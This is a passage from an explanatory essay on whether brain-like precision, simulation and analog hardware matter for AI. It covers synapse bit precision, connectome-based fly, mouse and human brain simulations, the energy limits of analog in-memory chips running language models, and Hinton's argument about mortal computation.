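Two-level synapses can do much worse in some networks. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, review earlier findings on networks that keep learning new patterns while old ones fade. If every memory involves a fixed share of the neurons, the information stored per two-level synapse shrinks towards zero as the network grows. Continuous synapses don't have this problem, and two-level synapses can avoid it if each memory involves only a very small share of the neurons that shrinks as the network grows. Even then, realistic networks perform far below the theoretical limit, and some that the researchers examined stored only 20% to 40% of what the theory predicts for infinitely large networks.

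These models memorise random patterns by simple rules, so we can't use them to predict how well a language model will do with 4-bit weights. But they show that extra precision can be nearly useless in one network and valuable in another. Researchers have successfully trained language models with three-valued weights, which is evidence that coarse weights can work, but not that they always work as well as finer ones.

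### Different kinds of coarseness

The measurements suggest that intelligence doesn't need unlimited precision. The synapses researchers have measured have a precision of a few bits each, and language models can also work with a few bits per weight. Networks with real-number weights can compute more than a Turing machine only if their weights have infinitely many useful digits, and nobody has found anything close to that in synapses.

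Although the numbers are similar, brains and language models use their levels differently. The levels Bartol and colleagues found are a fixed percentage apart, so the steps are finer among weak synapses than among strong ones, while the levels in the rounding example are evenly spaced. All the synapses they measured excite the receiving cell, whereas an artificial weight can be positive or negative. A digital chip reads a stored weight the same way every time, but a synapse with a release probability of 0.2 transmits nothing after four out of five impulses on average.

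A 4-bit network is therefore not a copy of a brain at lower resolution. However, low synaptic precision would make it easier to store the synaptic strengths needed to copy a brain. *More than MACs* cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses in the human brain. If 5 bits were enough for the strength of each, as the rat measurements suggest, all the strengths would fit into roughly 60 to 600 terabytes. A working copy would also need the wiring, the properties of the cells and the rules by which synapses change, and these could take up far more space.

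## Digital simulations of nerve cells and whole brains

To copy a brain, a computer must store the strengths of its synapses and calculate how each cell responds to its inputs from moment to moment. Researchers have simulated the responses of single cells since the 1950s. They can now simulate as many cells as a human brain contains, but only with a very crude model of each cell.

### A single cell

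In 1952, the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse, based on measurements of the squid's giant axon. The main one gives the rate of change of the voltage V across the membrane:

C × dV/dt = I − G₁m³h(V − E₁) − G₂n⁴(V − E₂) − G₃(V − E₃)

C is the charge the membrane holds per volt, and I is the incoming current. The other terms are the currents through sodium channels (1), potassium channels (2) and a constant leak (3). Each G is its path's maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, in which its rate of change depends on V. When an input raises V far enough, m rises quickly, which starts the feedback loop behind every impulse. A little later, h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, and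 n rises, which lets potassium out and brings V back down.

A computer can solve these equations with Euler's method or a more refined one, often in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that this takes a few hundred to well over a thousand arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. The much simpler leaky integrate-and-fire model takes only 4 to 40. Its voltage rises with each excitatory input and leaks away between inputs. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires and the voltage resets. More detailed models divide a cell's branches into many compartments, sometimes hundreds or thousands, each with its own voltage and channels.

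Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, studied how complicated such a detailed cell is by training artificial neural networks to imitate one. They started from a computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of excitatory cell in the cortex, with the branching shape of a real rat cell. They fed the model random patterns of synaptic input and trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. A network with a single unit between input and output was enough for a simple integrate-and-fire cell, while the pyramidal cell took seven layers of 128 units each. The seven-layer network also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the pyramidal cell's voltage.

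In the version they published in 2021, the network needed five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass much more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so neighbouring synapses that are active together can have more effect than the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer between input and output could imitate it.

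This result undermines any comparison that counts one artificial unit as one neuron, since by this measure it takes about 900 units to match a single pyramidal cell. But 900 isn't a reliable conversion factor. The researchers tried many designs, but nobody has proved that a smaller one couldn't work. The cell's response to random inputs may also be more complicated than anything the brain uses the cell for.

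The network was trained to imitate a detailed computer model of a nerve cell, so the experiment can't show that either program matches a living cell. It does show that a program can reproduce the detailed model's output without calculating what the model's ion channels do. The network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model, so a digital copy of a brain might need much less computing than its biology suggests.

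### A fly's brain

Researchers have traced the wiring diagram, or connectome, of the whole fruit fly brain from electron microscope images. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used it to simulate 127,400 integrate-and-fire cells with about 50 million synaptic connections. They took the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram and set each cell to excite or inhibit others based on the chemical it probably releases. The only number they left free to adjust was the effect of a single synapse.

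They first switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar. Activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, as it does in a hungry fly. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

In a stricter test, they activated 106 cell types one at a time, in the simulation and, using light, in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would move the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It missed four others that also moved it. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting no movement every time would have been right about 92. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are therefore better evidence for the model than its overall accuracy.

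Some of the model's errors have plausible biological explanations. Every simulated cell is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory cell alone changes nothing. In a live fly, the same cell might silence another inhibitory cell and so allow a third cell to fire. Shiu and colleagues suspect this is why the model failed for a cell type called Phantom. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that the model leaves out. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if those cells were silent.

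In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated body with 87 joints. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the fly model and co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, is Eon's head of engineering and owns part of the company. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. For example, virtual sugar activates taste cells. A few of the brain's output cells control walking speed, turning, grooming and feeding. The simulated fly finds food, stops to clean its antennae and eats.

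However, the brain model only steers the fly. Separate controllers, which Eon's team took from earlier work, move the legs, and they had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each output cell affects the body. It also included a model of the visual system, but this has little influence on what the fly does.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports a reply from Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington. The group connected a model of a worm's nervous system, which has about 300 neurons, to a simulated fly body and used reinforcement learning to train the connection between them. The fly walked, so a walking body is weak evidence that the brain model inside it is accurate. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

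The fly's wiring can still help a network control a body. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the connectome as the layout of an artificial network and trained it to control a simulated fly. They gave three other networks the same training. On the sharpest turns, the connectome network was off course by 8.3 degrees on average, compared with 13.6 for a version with shuffled connections, 13.9 for an ordinary layered network and 125 for a completely random one. But the ordinary network also learned to make the fly walk, and the researchers used an ordinary network to produce the demonstrations from which the connectome network first learned.

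Researchers have since published a map of a fly's entire nervous system and its links with the rest of the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Future models could use these links instead of hand-picked ones.

### Mouse and human brains

The most detailed simulation of a large part of a mammal's brain ran in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It modelled a mouse's whole cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, and divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, supplied data on cell types and on the connections between regions. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to compute.

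The simulated cortex can't learn, because its connections never change. It also lacks neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the behaviour of whole groups of cells, and has only a rough form of sensory input. Arkhipov said that running a model of this size "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The published video shows the cortex at rest, and neither account of the project reports the cortex performing any task.

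Human-scale simulations use much simpler cells. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the Digital Twin Brain, which ran 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. Its wiring came from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each containing about two million neurons on average. The scans show how likely two cubes are to be connected, but not which cells connect to which. After researchers tuned the model to match scans of brain activity, its signals correlated at 0.75 with the measured ones across the cortex. This is a modest success, because scans combine the activity of huge numbers of cells, and many different model settings could produce the same combined signal.

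*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of synapses to 100 trillion on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, again with wiring based on scans. To save memory, the program recalculates connections when it needs them instead of storing them all, which is possible because it generated them by rule. A real person's synapses partly record what that person has learned, so no short rule could regenerate them. CerebroSim shows that a computer can simulate a network as large as a human brain, but the network isn't a copy of anyone's brain.

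These projects also show that arithmetic isn't the main hardware problem. CerebroSim performed 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of what its processors could do in theory, and the mouse simulation used less than 2% of Fugaku's capacity. Much of the difficulty lies in moving data, because each impulse is a tiny message that may have to reach thousands of cells on different processors. This bottleneck is getting worse because processors have become about three times faster every two years, while the connections between them have improved only 1.4-fold.

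### Missing measurements

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the shortage of data is a more fundamental obstacle than hardware. The worm *C. elegans*, for example, has only about 300 neurons. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and a single modern graphics chip could easily run a detailed model of it. Yet existing models reproduce only some of the worm's behaviours. According to one analysis that Zanichelli and colleagues cite, a model that learned the worm's neural activity purely from recordings would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

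A wiring diagram leaves out much of what a model needs. Electron microscope images show where the synapses are, but reveal little about which receptors and ion channels they contain. To fill these gaps, researchers would ideally record every neuron in an animal and then map the same animal's brain. The best simultaneous recordings with single-cell resolution so far cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm.

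The shortage is far worse for humans. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons. The first release included only 104 that people had fully checked, and each took more than three and a half hours to check. At current speeds, imaging an entire human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Recording every cell in a living human brain may never be possible, so making a faithful copy would probably require inferring what cells do from their structure and chemistry.

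Better AI for tracing cells is reducing part of this cost. The price of mapping one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. Other imaging methods might lower the price much further. In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute estimated that full emulations of the fly and zebrafish brains are three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away.

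### How much computing a human brain would take

In Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Kurzweil's figures of 10^16 for the brain's functions and 10^19 for the processes inside its cells both fall within this range. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a copy needs.

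The figures above are enough for some rough calculations. They assume 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses and a simulation that runs at the speed of a real brain:

| What the computer calculates | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire cells, without synapses | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley cells at 1,000 operations per millisecond, without synapses | 9 × 10^16 |
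| The same cells with five compartments each | 4 × 10^17 |
| Synapses, if each needs at least one operation every 0.1 milliseconds | At least 10^18 |
| Synapses, if each needs at least one operation per impulse and receives one impulse per second | At least 10^14 |
| Cells as detailed as those in the mouse simulation, scaled up by number of neurons | 2 × 10^21 |

The two rows for synapses differ 10,000-fold for the same brain. Neurons in the human cortex often fire only 0.5 to 4 times per second on average, so a program that updates every synapse at every step does mostly unnecessary work. A program that updates a synapse only when an impulse arrives avoids this, but it has to keep track of all the impulses. Some neuromorphic chips work this way. Simulating individual atoms takes so much computing that researchers can follow a few proteins for only millionths of a second, so nobody expects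 to simulate a brain at that level.

Existing hardware is fast enough for the lower estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of xAI's original Colossus cluster, with 100,000 chips, at more than 10^20 low-precision operations per second. That would be enough for every row except the last if the chips could run near full speed, but they don't in brain simulations. Reaching 10^30 operations per second would require ten billion such clusters.

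These estimates are for copying a brain, but matching what a brain can do might take much less. Evolution had to build brains out of living cells, which also have to feed and repair themselves, but a program can leave out whatever doesn't affect the answer. The network that imitated a pyramidal cell did this on a small scale.

### Whether a digital brain would think faster

Transistors can switch billions of times per second, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times. Contrary to a common argument, this doesn't show that a digital mind would think millions of times faster than a person, because one transistor switch is not equivalent to one neural impulse. Even a simple simulated neuron takes thousands of arithmetic operations per second of brain time, and each operation involves a great many transistors. The brain's neurons also all work at once, whereas each processor in a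 simulation has to handle thousands or millions of cells in turn.

More processors would help, but they have to exchange impulses. If a simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds ran a million times faster than a brain, each step would have to finish in a tenth of a billionth of a second, in which light travels three centimetres. On LineShine, a message between neighbouring nodes takes about a millionth of a second. If some impulses have to arrive by the next step, this delay alone limits the machine to about 90 times the speed of a brain. More compact hardware could go faster, and signals with longer natural delays leave more time for delivery. In practice, the mouse and human simulations have run dozens of times slower than real time.

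The argument is stronger for AI that doesn't simulate neurons, because it avoids most of the work that simulation requires. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than any person. How much faster such an AI would be depends on the task, so it can't be calculated from switching speeds alone. Work that depends on slow physical experiments would speed up less than work done entirely on a computer.

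Simulations have so far revealed no barrier to representing nerve cells digitally. The fly model's known failures plausibly come from missing biology, such as neuropeptides and background activity, which programmers could add. These results support Kurzweil's premise only weakly, because no simulation is yet accurate enough for researchers to detect a subtle analog effect among the larger errors. Nobody has produced a simulated mammalian brain that thinks. Building capable AI by faithfully copying a brain would cost trillions of dollars at current mapping prices and require measurements that nobody knows how to make in a living person.

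## Noise, energy and test results of analog and brain-like chips

A human brain runs on about 12 watts, according to Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998), while the supercomputers that simulate brains use megawatts. Engineers who build analog AI chips hope to narrow this gap by doing the same calculations as digital chips with less energy. They don't expect analog chips to calculate anything that digital ones can't. Whether analog chips can save energy depends largely on how precise the calculations have to be.

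### What an extra bit costs

Heat makes the electrons in a circuit move at random, so there is always some noise in the voltage on a capacitor, a component that stores charge. The average of the squared noise is kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and C is the charge the capacitor holds per volt. A larger capacitor has less noise but takes more energy to charge to the same voltage.

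A sine wave that fills a range of V volts has an average squared voltage of V²/8, so its signal-to-noise ratio is CV²/(8kT). Charging the capacitor once per cycle takes an energy of CV² from the supply. Together, these give the minimum energy per cycle:

E = 8kT × signal-to-noise ratio

This is why *Power, accuracy and noise aspects in CMOS mixed-signal* predicts ten times the power for every 10 decibels of signal-to-noise ratio. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, expresses the same law in bits. One more bit of precision means half as much noise voltage, which takes a capacitor four times as large and so four times the energy. At room temperature, the formula gives these minimums, in femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule):

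| Precision | Minimum analog energy per cycle |
|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.013 femtojoules |
| 8 bits | 3.3 femtojoules |
| 12 bits | 830 femtojoules |
| 16 bits | 213,000 femtojoules |

Going from 8 to 16 bits multiplies the minimum energy for analog computation by 4^8, or 65,536. Digital energy grows much more slowly. An adder handles each digit once, so doubling the number of digits takes about twice the energy. A simple multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so it needs about four times the energy. Murmann reports that a digital circuit can multiply two 16-bit numbers and add the result to a total using only 75 femtojoules, and that newer chips can do the same operation with fewer bits using less than 10.

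At 16 bits, even a perfect analog circuit would use thousands of times more energy than a digital one. At 4 bits, thermal noise hardly matters, and the analog circuit can use less energy because it is simpler. Murmann estimates that analog circuits can be better below roughly 8 bits. Real analog circuits need more energy than the minimum, partly because no two components on a chip are identical. Larger components match better but use more power. An article in ACM Queue explains that engineers can often correct mismatches by calibration instead, but that calibration can't correct thermal noise.

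Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient computer mixes analog and digital methods, spreading information over many wires that each have only moderate precision. By the formula above, four wires with 4 bits each need about 0.05 femtojoules in total, while one wire with 16 bits needs 213,000. Splitting a number this way requires extra circuits to combine the parts and restore the signals. Sarpeshkar thinks the brain probably uses such a mix and that this helps explain its efficiency. The measurements of synapses fit this idea, since each synapse seems to hold only a few bits and a cell may have thousands of them.

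AI engineers became interested in analog circuits because language models can work with about 4 bits per weight, which is well within the range where analog circuits should use less energy than digital ones. Training is harder to do in analog because it generally needs at least 8 bits.

### Multiplying with currents

Digital AI chips use energy to move data as well as to do arithmetic. By Murmann's figures, reading a byte from a small memory takes about 1,000 femtojoules, 13 times as much as a 16-bit multiplication and addition. A language model uses billions of weights for every word it generates, so moving the weights can take more energy than calculating with them. In-memory computing avoids most of this movement by doing the arithmetic inside the memory.

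The usual design is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each device stores a weight as a conductance, which is the current it lets through per volt. In phase-change memory, engineers set the conductance by making more or less of a tiny piece of material crystalline. The grid then multiplies a matrix of weights by a list of inputs in four steps:

1. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input into a voltage and applies it to one row of the grid.
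2. Every device lets through a current equal to the voltage times its conductance. This is Ohm's law, and it does the multiplying.
3. All the currents in a column flow into the same wire, where they add up.
4. An analog-to-digital converter measures the total current in each column and turns it back into a number.

Suppose the two inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the two devices in the first column let through 10 and 30 microamperes per volt. Their currents are 2 and 3 microamperes, so the column carries 5 microamperes. If the devices in the second column let through 20 and 5 microamperes per volt, that column carries 4.5 microamperes. Both results appear at the same time. A grid with 512 rows and 512 columns does 262,144 multiplications at once, and the weights stay where they are stored.

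Conductances can't be negative, so many analog AI chips store each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices. Analog AI chips are hybrids because they also rely on digital circuits. When a matrix is too large for one grid, they split it across several, and digital circuits add up the partial results. Digital circuits also handle a transformer's attention step, which weighs parts of the input against one another, because the numbers it multiplies change with every text.

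Some of the saving comes from putting arithmetic close to the memory, which digital chips can also do. Murmann found that, for networks with one-bit weights, digital chips with a similar layout came close to the analog chips' 4 femtojoules per operation. He expects a larger analog advantage with several bits per weight. He calculates that 4-bit analog arithmetic could use less than 10 femtojoules per operation, while good digital designs use 150 to 200 at 8 bits, though part of that difference comes from the lower precision.

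### Device errors and the cost of conversion

Memory devices don't hold their weights exactly. Programming leaves a small error in each conductance, and reading it adds random noise. The conductance also drifts over time, especially in phase-change memory. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, modelled two kinds of device and estimated that one day after programming, each weight is precise to about 4 bits. Engineers can reprogram the devices, but Ulmann and colleagues note that this takes a lot of energy and gradually wears them out.

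The converters are often a bigger problem. Digital circuits process the results between layers, so signals have to be converted to digital and back at each layer. This can take more energy and chip area than the analog calculation, a problem Ulmann and colleagues call the "ADC wall", after the analog-to-digital converter. Tall columns help because all the devices in a column share one conversion. But if a conversion took as much energy as 1,000 analog multiplications and a column had 512 rows, conversion would still triple the energy per multiplication.

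Simpler converters have fewer levels, and a 6-bit converter has only 64. As with rounded weights, a few very large totals mean the levels must be spaced far apart to cover them, so small differences are lost. A narrower range keeps the small differences but cuts off the largest totals. A chip could avoid the problem by keeping its signals analog from first layer to last, but errors would build up because nothing would restore the signals along the way.

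### Language models on analog chips

In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023), IBM researchers ran a speech recognition neural network with 45 million weights on real chips, using more than 140 million phase-change devices. The chips had no digital processors, so the researchers did some of the supporting calculations elsewhere.

A later IBM test, *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, used a small language model with 7.1 million weights. Each weight used about four devices. On seven language tasks, the chip's average accuracy was 1.8% below that of a digital computer. Drift would have lowered accuracy by roughly another 5% over 30 days, but recalibration reduced this loss to less than 1%. ALBERT is a real transformer, but thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

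Researchers have mostly tested larger models on simulated chips. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, Chalas and colleagues used an existing statistical model of the programming errors on a real 64-core phase-change chip to add similar errors to the weights of two language models on digital computers. Without any preparation for these errors, the larger model, Phi-3-mini, saw its average score over nine tests fall from 70.0% to 62.0%. Its score on a test of school mathematics, where one wrong step can spoil the answer, fell from 80% to 58%.

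The researchers then trained the models to tolerate errors. The original model generated the training text, and a copy learned to match the original's predictions while random noise disturbed the copy's weights. The researchers also limited the size of the largest weights, which let the smaller ones use more of the available range of conductance. This limit helped even more than the noise did. The retrained Phi-3-mini reached 66.2% on the simulated chip and 71% on the mathematics test. The training used 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words), less than 1% of the original model's training data, but still took 96 graphics chips more than nine days.

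Karfakis and Gupta achieved a similar recovery without retraining. They mainly use a rotation, which mixes an array's outputs before conversion so that none is much larger than the rest. Suppose four columns would produce the totals 8, 0, 0 and 0. Engineers can program the weights so that the columns produce 4, 4, 4 and 4 instead. The converter then needs to cover only half the range, so its levels can be twice as fine. A digital circuit then turns the four numbers back into 8, 0, 0 and 0. Mixing the weights in a similar way also keeps a few large weights from crowding the others into a small part of the range. The extra digital work is less than 1% of the total.

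The largest model tested, Phi-4, has 14 billion weights. On a simulated chip with resistive memory and 6-bit converters, its score fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-way multiple-choice questions. The rotations and a few related changes raised it to 72.2%. The method worked less well for small models.

| Study | Model | Digital accuracy | Simulated analog, unprepared | Simulated analog, prepared |
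|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchel and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Büchel and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion weights | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| Karfakis and Gupta | Phi-4, 14 billion weights | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |

The two studies used different tests and different assumptions about the chip, so the table can't show which method is better. Phi-4 lost far more at first partly because its simulation included coarse converters and a day of drift, while the unprepared models in the IBM study were tested with only programming errors. When Karfakis and Gupta recreated IBM's conditions, their version of Phi-3-mini came within 1.3 percentage points of the retrained one.

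*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) had already found heavy accuracy losses in a simulated analog version of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Training small add-on networks recovered up to 38 percentage points on one of nine tests, but the model remained less accurate than the digital original. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), earlier analog work on large models had mostly stopped at 1 to 3 billion weights. A 14-billion-weight model is a clear advance, though leading models are much larger.

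These results suggest that analog hardware can run useful language models, but they give no sign that it makes the models more intelligent. In every case, preparation at best brought the analog version close to the digital one. Büchel and colleagues also rounded their retrained Phi-3-mini to 4 bits for a digital chip, and it scored 66.6%, practically the same as on the simulated analog chip. The choice between the two would therefore depend on energy, speed or price.

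The evidence on energy is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that in-memory chips could be 40 to 140 times as efficient as Nvidia's A100 graphics chip for models that fit on them. Büchel and colleagues cite a projected efficiency gain of up to a thousandfold for chips with stacked memory. Both figures come from design studies, not measurements of a finished product running a large model. The A100 dates from 2020, and digital chips have become more efficient since.

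### High precision from coarse parts

Analog circuits can also produce precise answers if they work in several rounds. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine the team built at Peking University to solve equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b is a known list of numbers and x is the unknown list. Such equations are common in science and wireless communication.

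The method works even for a single equation, such as 3x = 1. Suppose a crude analog divider multiplies by 0.3 when it should multiply by a third. Its first answer is 0.3. Checking this gives 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is 0.1 too small. The divider turns this error into a correction of 0.03, and the answer becomes 0.33. The next round adds 0.003. Each round adds a correct digit, even though the divider's accuracy stays the same.

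In the Peking machine, one analog circuit gives a rough solution for the whole matrix at once, typically accurate to only two or three bits. Another set of arrays checks the solution by precise multiplication. Each device in these arrays has only eight levels, or 3 bits, so the researchers split every number in the matrix into 3-bit pieces, multiplied the pieces separately and combined the results. For 16-by-16 matrices, the machine reached 24-bit precision after ten rounds, about as precise as the 32-bit numbers that scientific software often uses. After three rounds, it also decoded radio signals from a simulated system of 128 antennas as accurately as a digital processor.

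This result is consistent with the rule that precision takes a lot of resources in analog circuits, because no single voltage in the machine carries 24 bits. The machine uses fixed levels, separate digits and frequent conversion, which are digital techniques, and an ordinary computer controls the process. The experiment is a good example of the mix of analog and digital that Sarpeshkar recommended.

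The machine became known for a claim that it could be 1,000 times faster than leading digital processors. Peking University (2025) connected this figure with "future improvements". According to the paper, the figure assumes larger arrays and faster circuits than the team has built. It is also relative to a single core of a graphics chip, and Nvidia's H100 has more than 14,000 cores. Using the circuit speeds they had measured, Zuo and colleagues estimated that a machine for 128-row matrices would be about ten times as fast as one core and three to five times as energy-efficient. The energy estimate is more informative because it does not depend on the number of cores counted.

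### Digital chips that imitate the brain

The largest neuromorphic machines are digital, although people often treat "neuromorphic" and "analog" as the same thing. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, connects a million ordinary processor cores, which exchange simulated nerve impulses as small packets of data. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, contains 1,152 digital chips and can simulate up to 1.15 billion simple neurons with 128 billion synapses. BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, uses analog circuits that behave like nerve cells but run about a thousand times faster. It is much smaller than the two digital systems.

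Digital neuromorphic chips save energy mainly because each unit calculates only when an impulse reaches it. Each unit's memory is also close by. This design works best when few units are active at a time. In an ordinary transformer, most units take part in every step, so there is less idle time in which to save energy.

Hala Point uses up to 2,600 watts. A human brain has about 75 times as many neurons and runs on 12 watts, so it uses roughly 16,000 times less power per neuron, even though real neurons are far more complicated. Hala Point and SpiNNaker show that engineers can copy the brain's separate, event-driven units without copying its analog signals. Spiking language models are a more direct test of whether impulses make a network more capable.

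### Learning on an analog device

In all the language-model studies above, the main training had already been done on digital computers. Büchel and colleagues consider analog in-memory chips "rather unsuitable for training" and expect them to be used to run trained models. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) kept the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters fixed on simulated analog arrays and trained adapters there, which is still far from training a leading model from scratch. Their method accumulates small changes until they are large enough to program, as in training with coarse digital weights.

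Backpropagation, the usual training method, is awkward on analog chips. It sends information about the error backwards through the network, which takes extra circuits. It also requires knowing how each part responds, but real devices deviate from their specifications. Ulmann and colleagues describe an alternative called equilibrium propagation, in which the circuit itself computes the corrections.

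The method uses circuits that settle into a state of minimum energy, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. For each example, the circuit first settles freely, then settles again after a slight push moves its output towards the right answer. Each adjustable device changes according to the difference between the squares of its own voltage in the two runs.

In a simple example, a circuit has a 1-volt input, an adjustable resistor from the input to the output, and a fixed resistor from the output to zero volts. The two resistors start out equal, so the output settles at 0.5 volts, but it should be 0.6. In the free run, the voltage across the adjustable resistor is 0.5. In the second run, a small push raises the output to 0.51, which leaves 0.49 across the resistor. The difference of the squares is 0.25 − 0.2401 = 0.0099. Because it is positive, the rule raises the resistor's conductance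 slightly, and next time the output settles a little closer to 0.6.

In a large network, every device can do this at the same time using only its own two voltages, so no error signal has to travel back through the layers. The rule also doesn't require a precise description of the devices, because any peculiarities of the hardware affect both runs. Coupled learning, a closely related method, differs mainly in how it pushes the output. These methods remove one of the main obstacles to analog training, but it is still unknown whether they can train anything as capable as a modern language model.

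### Mortal computation

A network that learns to use the peculiarities of one chip may not work on another. Geoffrey Hinton (2023) made this problem central to an argument about analog and digital intelligence in the lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*. He observed that digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing because the same program has to run identically on different machines. In return, the program is "immortal", meaning that if one machine breaks, another can run an exact copy.

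Hinton suggested that engineers could build learning machines from cheap, very low-power analog circuits and let each machine learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware, as brains do. The drawback, in his words quoted in a Noema essay, is that "When that hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge". Such a machine can pass on what it knows only by teaching, which is slow and loses much of the detail.

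Digital copies of a neural network can share knowledge directly. Suppose a thousand copies each study different material. Each one calculates how its weights should change, a computer averages the changes, and every copy applies the average. Every copy then benefits from material that only one has seen. This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Analog chips have different quirks, so the same change to the corresponding device on each chip could have different effects.

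Hinton's argument therefore favours digital hardware for superintelligence, even though analog hardware may use less energy. But the tests of analog chips suggest that mortality is a matter of degree. Ulmann and colleagues agree that a network usually needs at least some fine-tuning for the particular system that will run it. Büchel and colleagues, however, trained their models to tolerate errors in general. They tested Phi-3-mini with ten random sets of programming errors, roughly like copying it onto ten chips. On the mathematics test, retraining reduced the standard deviation of the model's scores from about 8 percentage points to about 1. Such a model can move from chip to chip, but it gains nothing from any chip's quirks. Engineers can choose between exploiting the hardware fully and being able to copy what a model has learned.

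The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár objects that the digital advantage depends on how much each copy learns from an experience. If a thousand copies each learn a thousandth as much from a page as a person does, together they learn only as much from a thousand pages as the person learns from one. Phi-3-mini's training suggests that the objection is serious. Its original training data must have exceeded 2 trillion tokens, since 20 billion were less than 1% of it. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. The model saw thousands of times more language than such a person and is still worse at many things.

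How much this matters depends on how much experience is available. When text is plentiful, digital copies can make up for slow learning by training on more of it, and they can easily share what each one learns. But when experience is scarce, as in a science where each experiment takes a year, a thousand copies have little to divide among themselves, and the learner that gets the most from each result has the advantage. Copies also gain less from sharing when they have studied nearly the same material.

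Huszár's objection does not show that analog hardware is necessary. If brains learn more per experience because they have a better learning rule, programmers who discovered that rule could run it on digital machines and still copy the results. If the advantage came from the physics of nerve tissue, a digital simulation might need far more energy to match it, but the simulation would need training only once.

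## Experiments that add or remove brain-like features

If brains owe some of their ability to a particular design, copying that design into a program ought to make the program better. The most useful experiments compare two networks that differ in one brain-like feature but have the same size, training data and computing. In an ablation, researchers remove one component to see how much it contributed. A perfect match is hard to arrange because a new feature often adds computing, which usually improves a network whether or not the feature was inspired by the brain.

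### A slow module and a fast one

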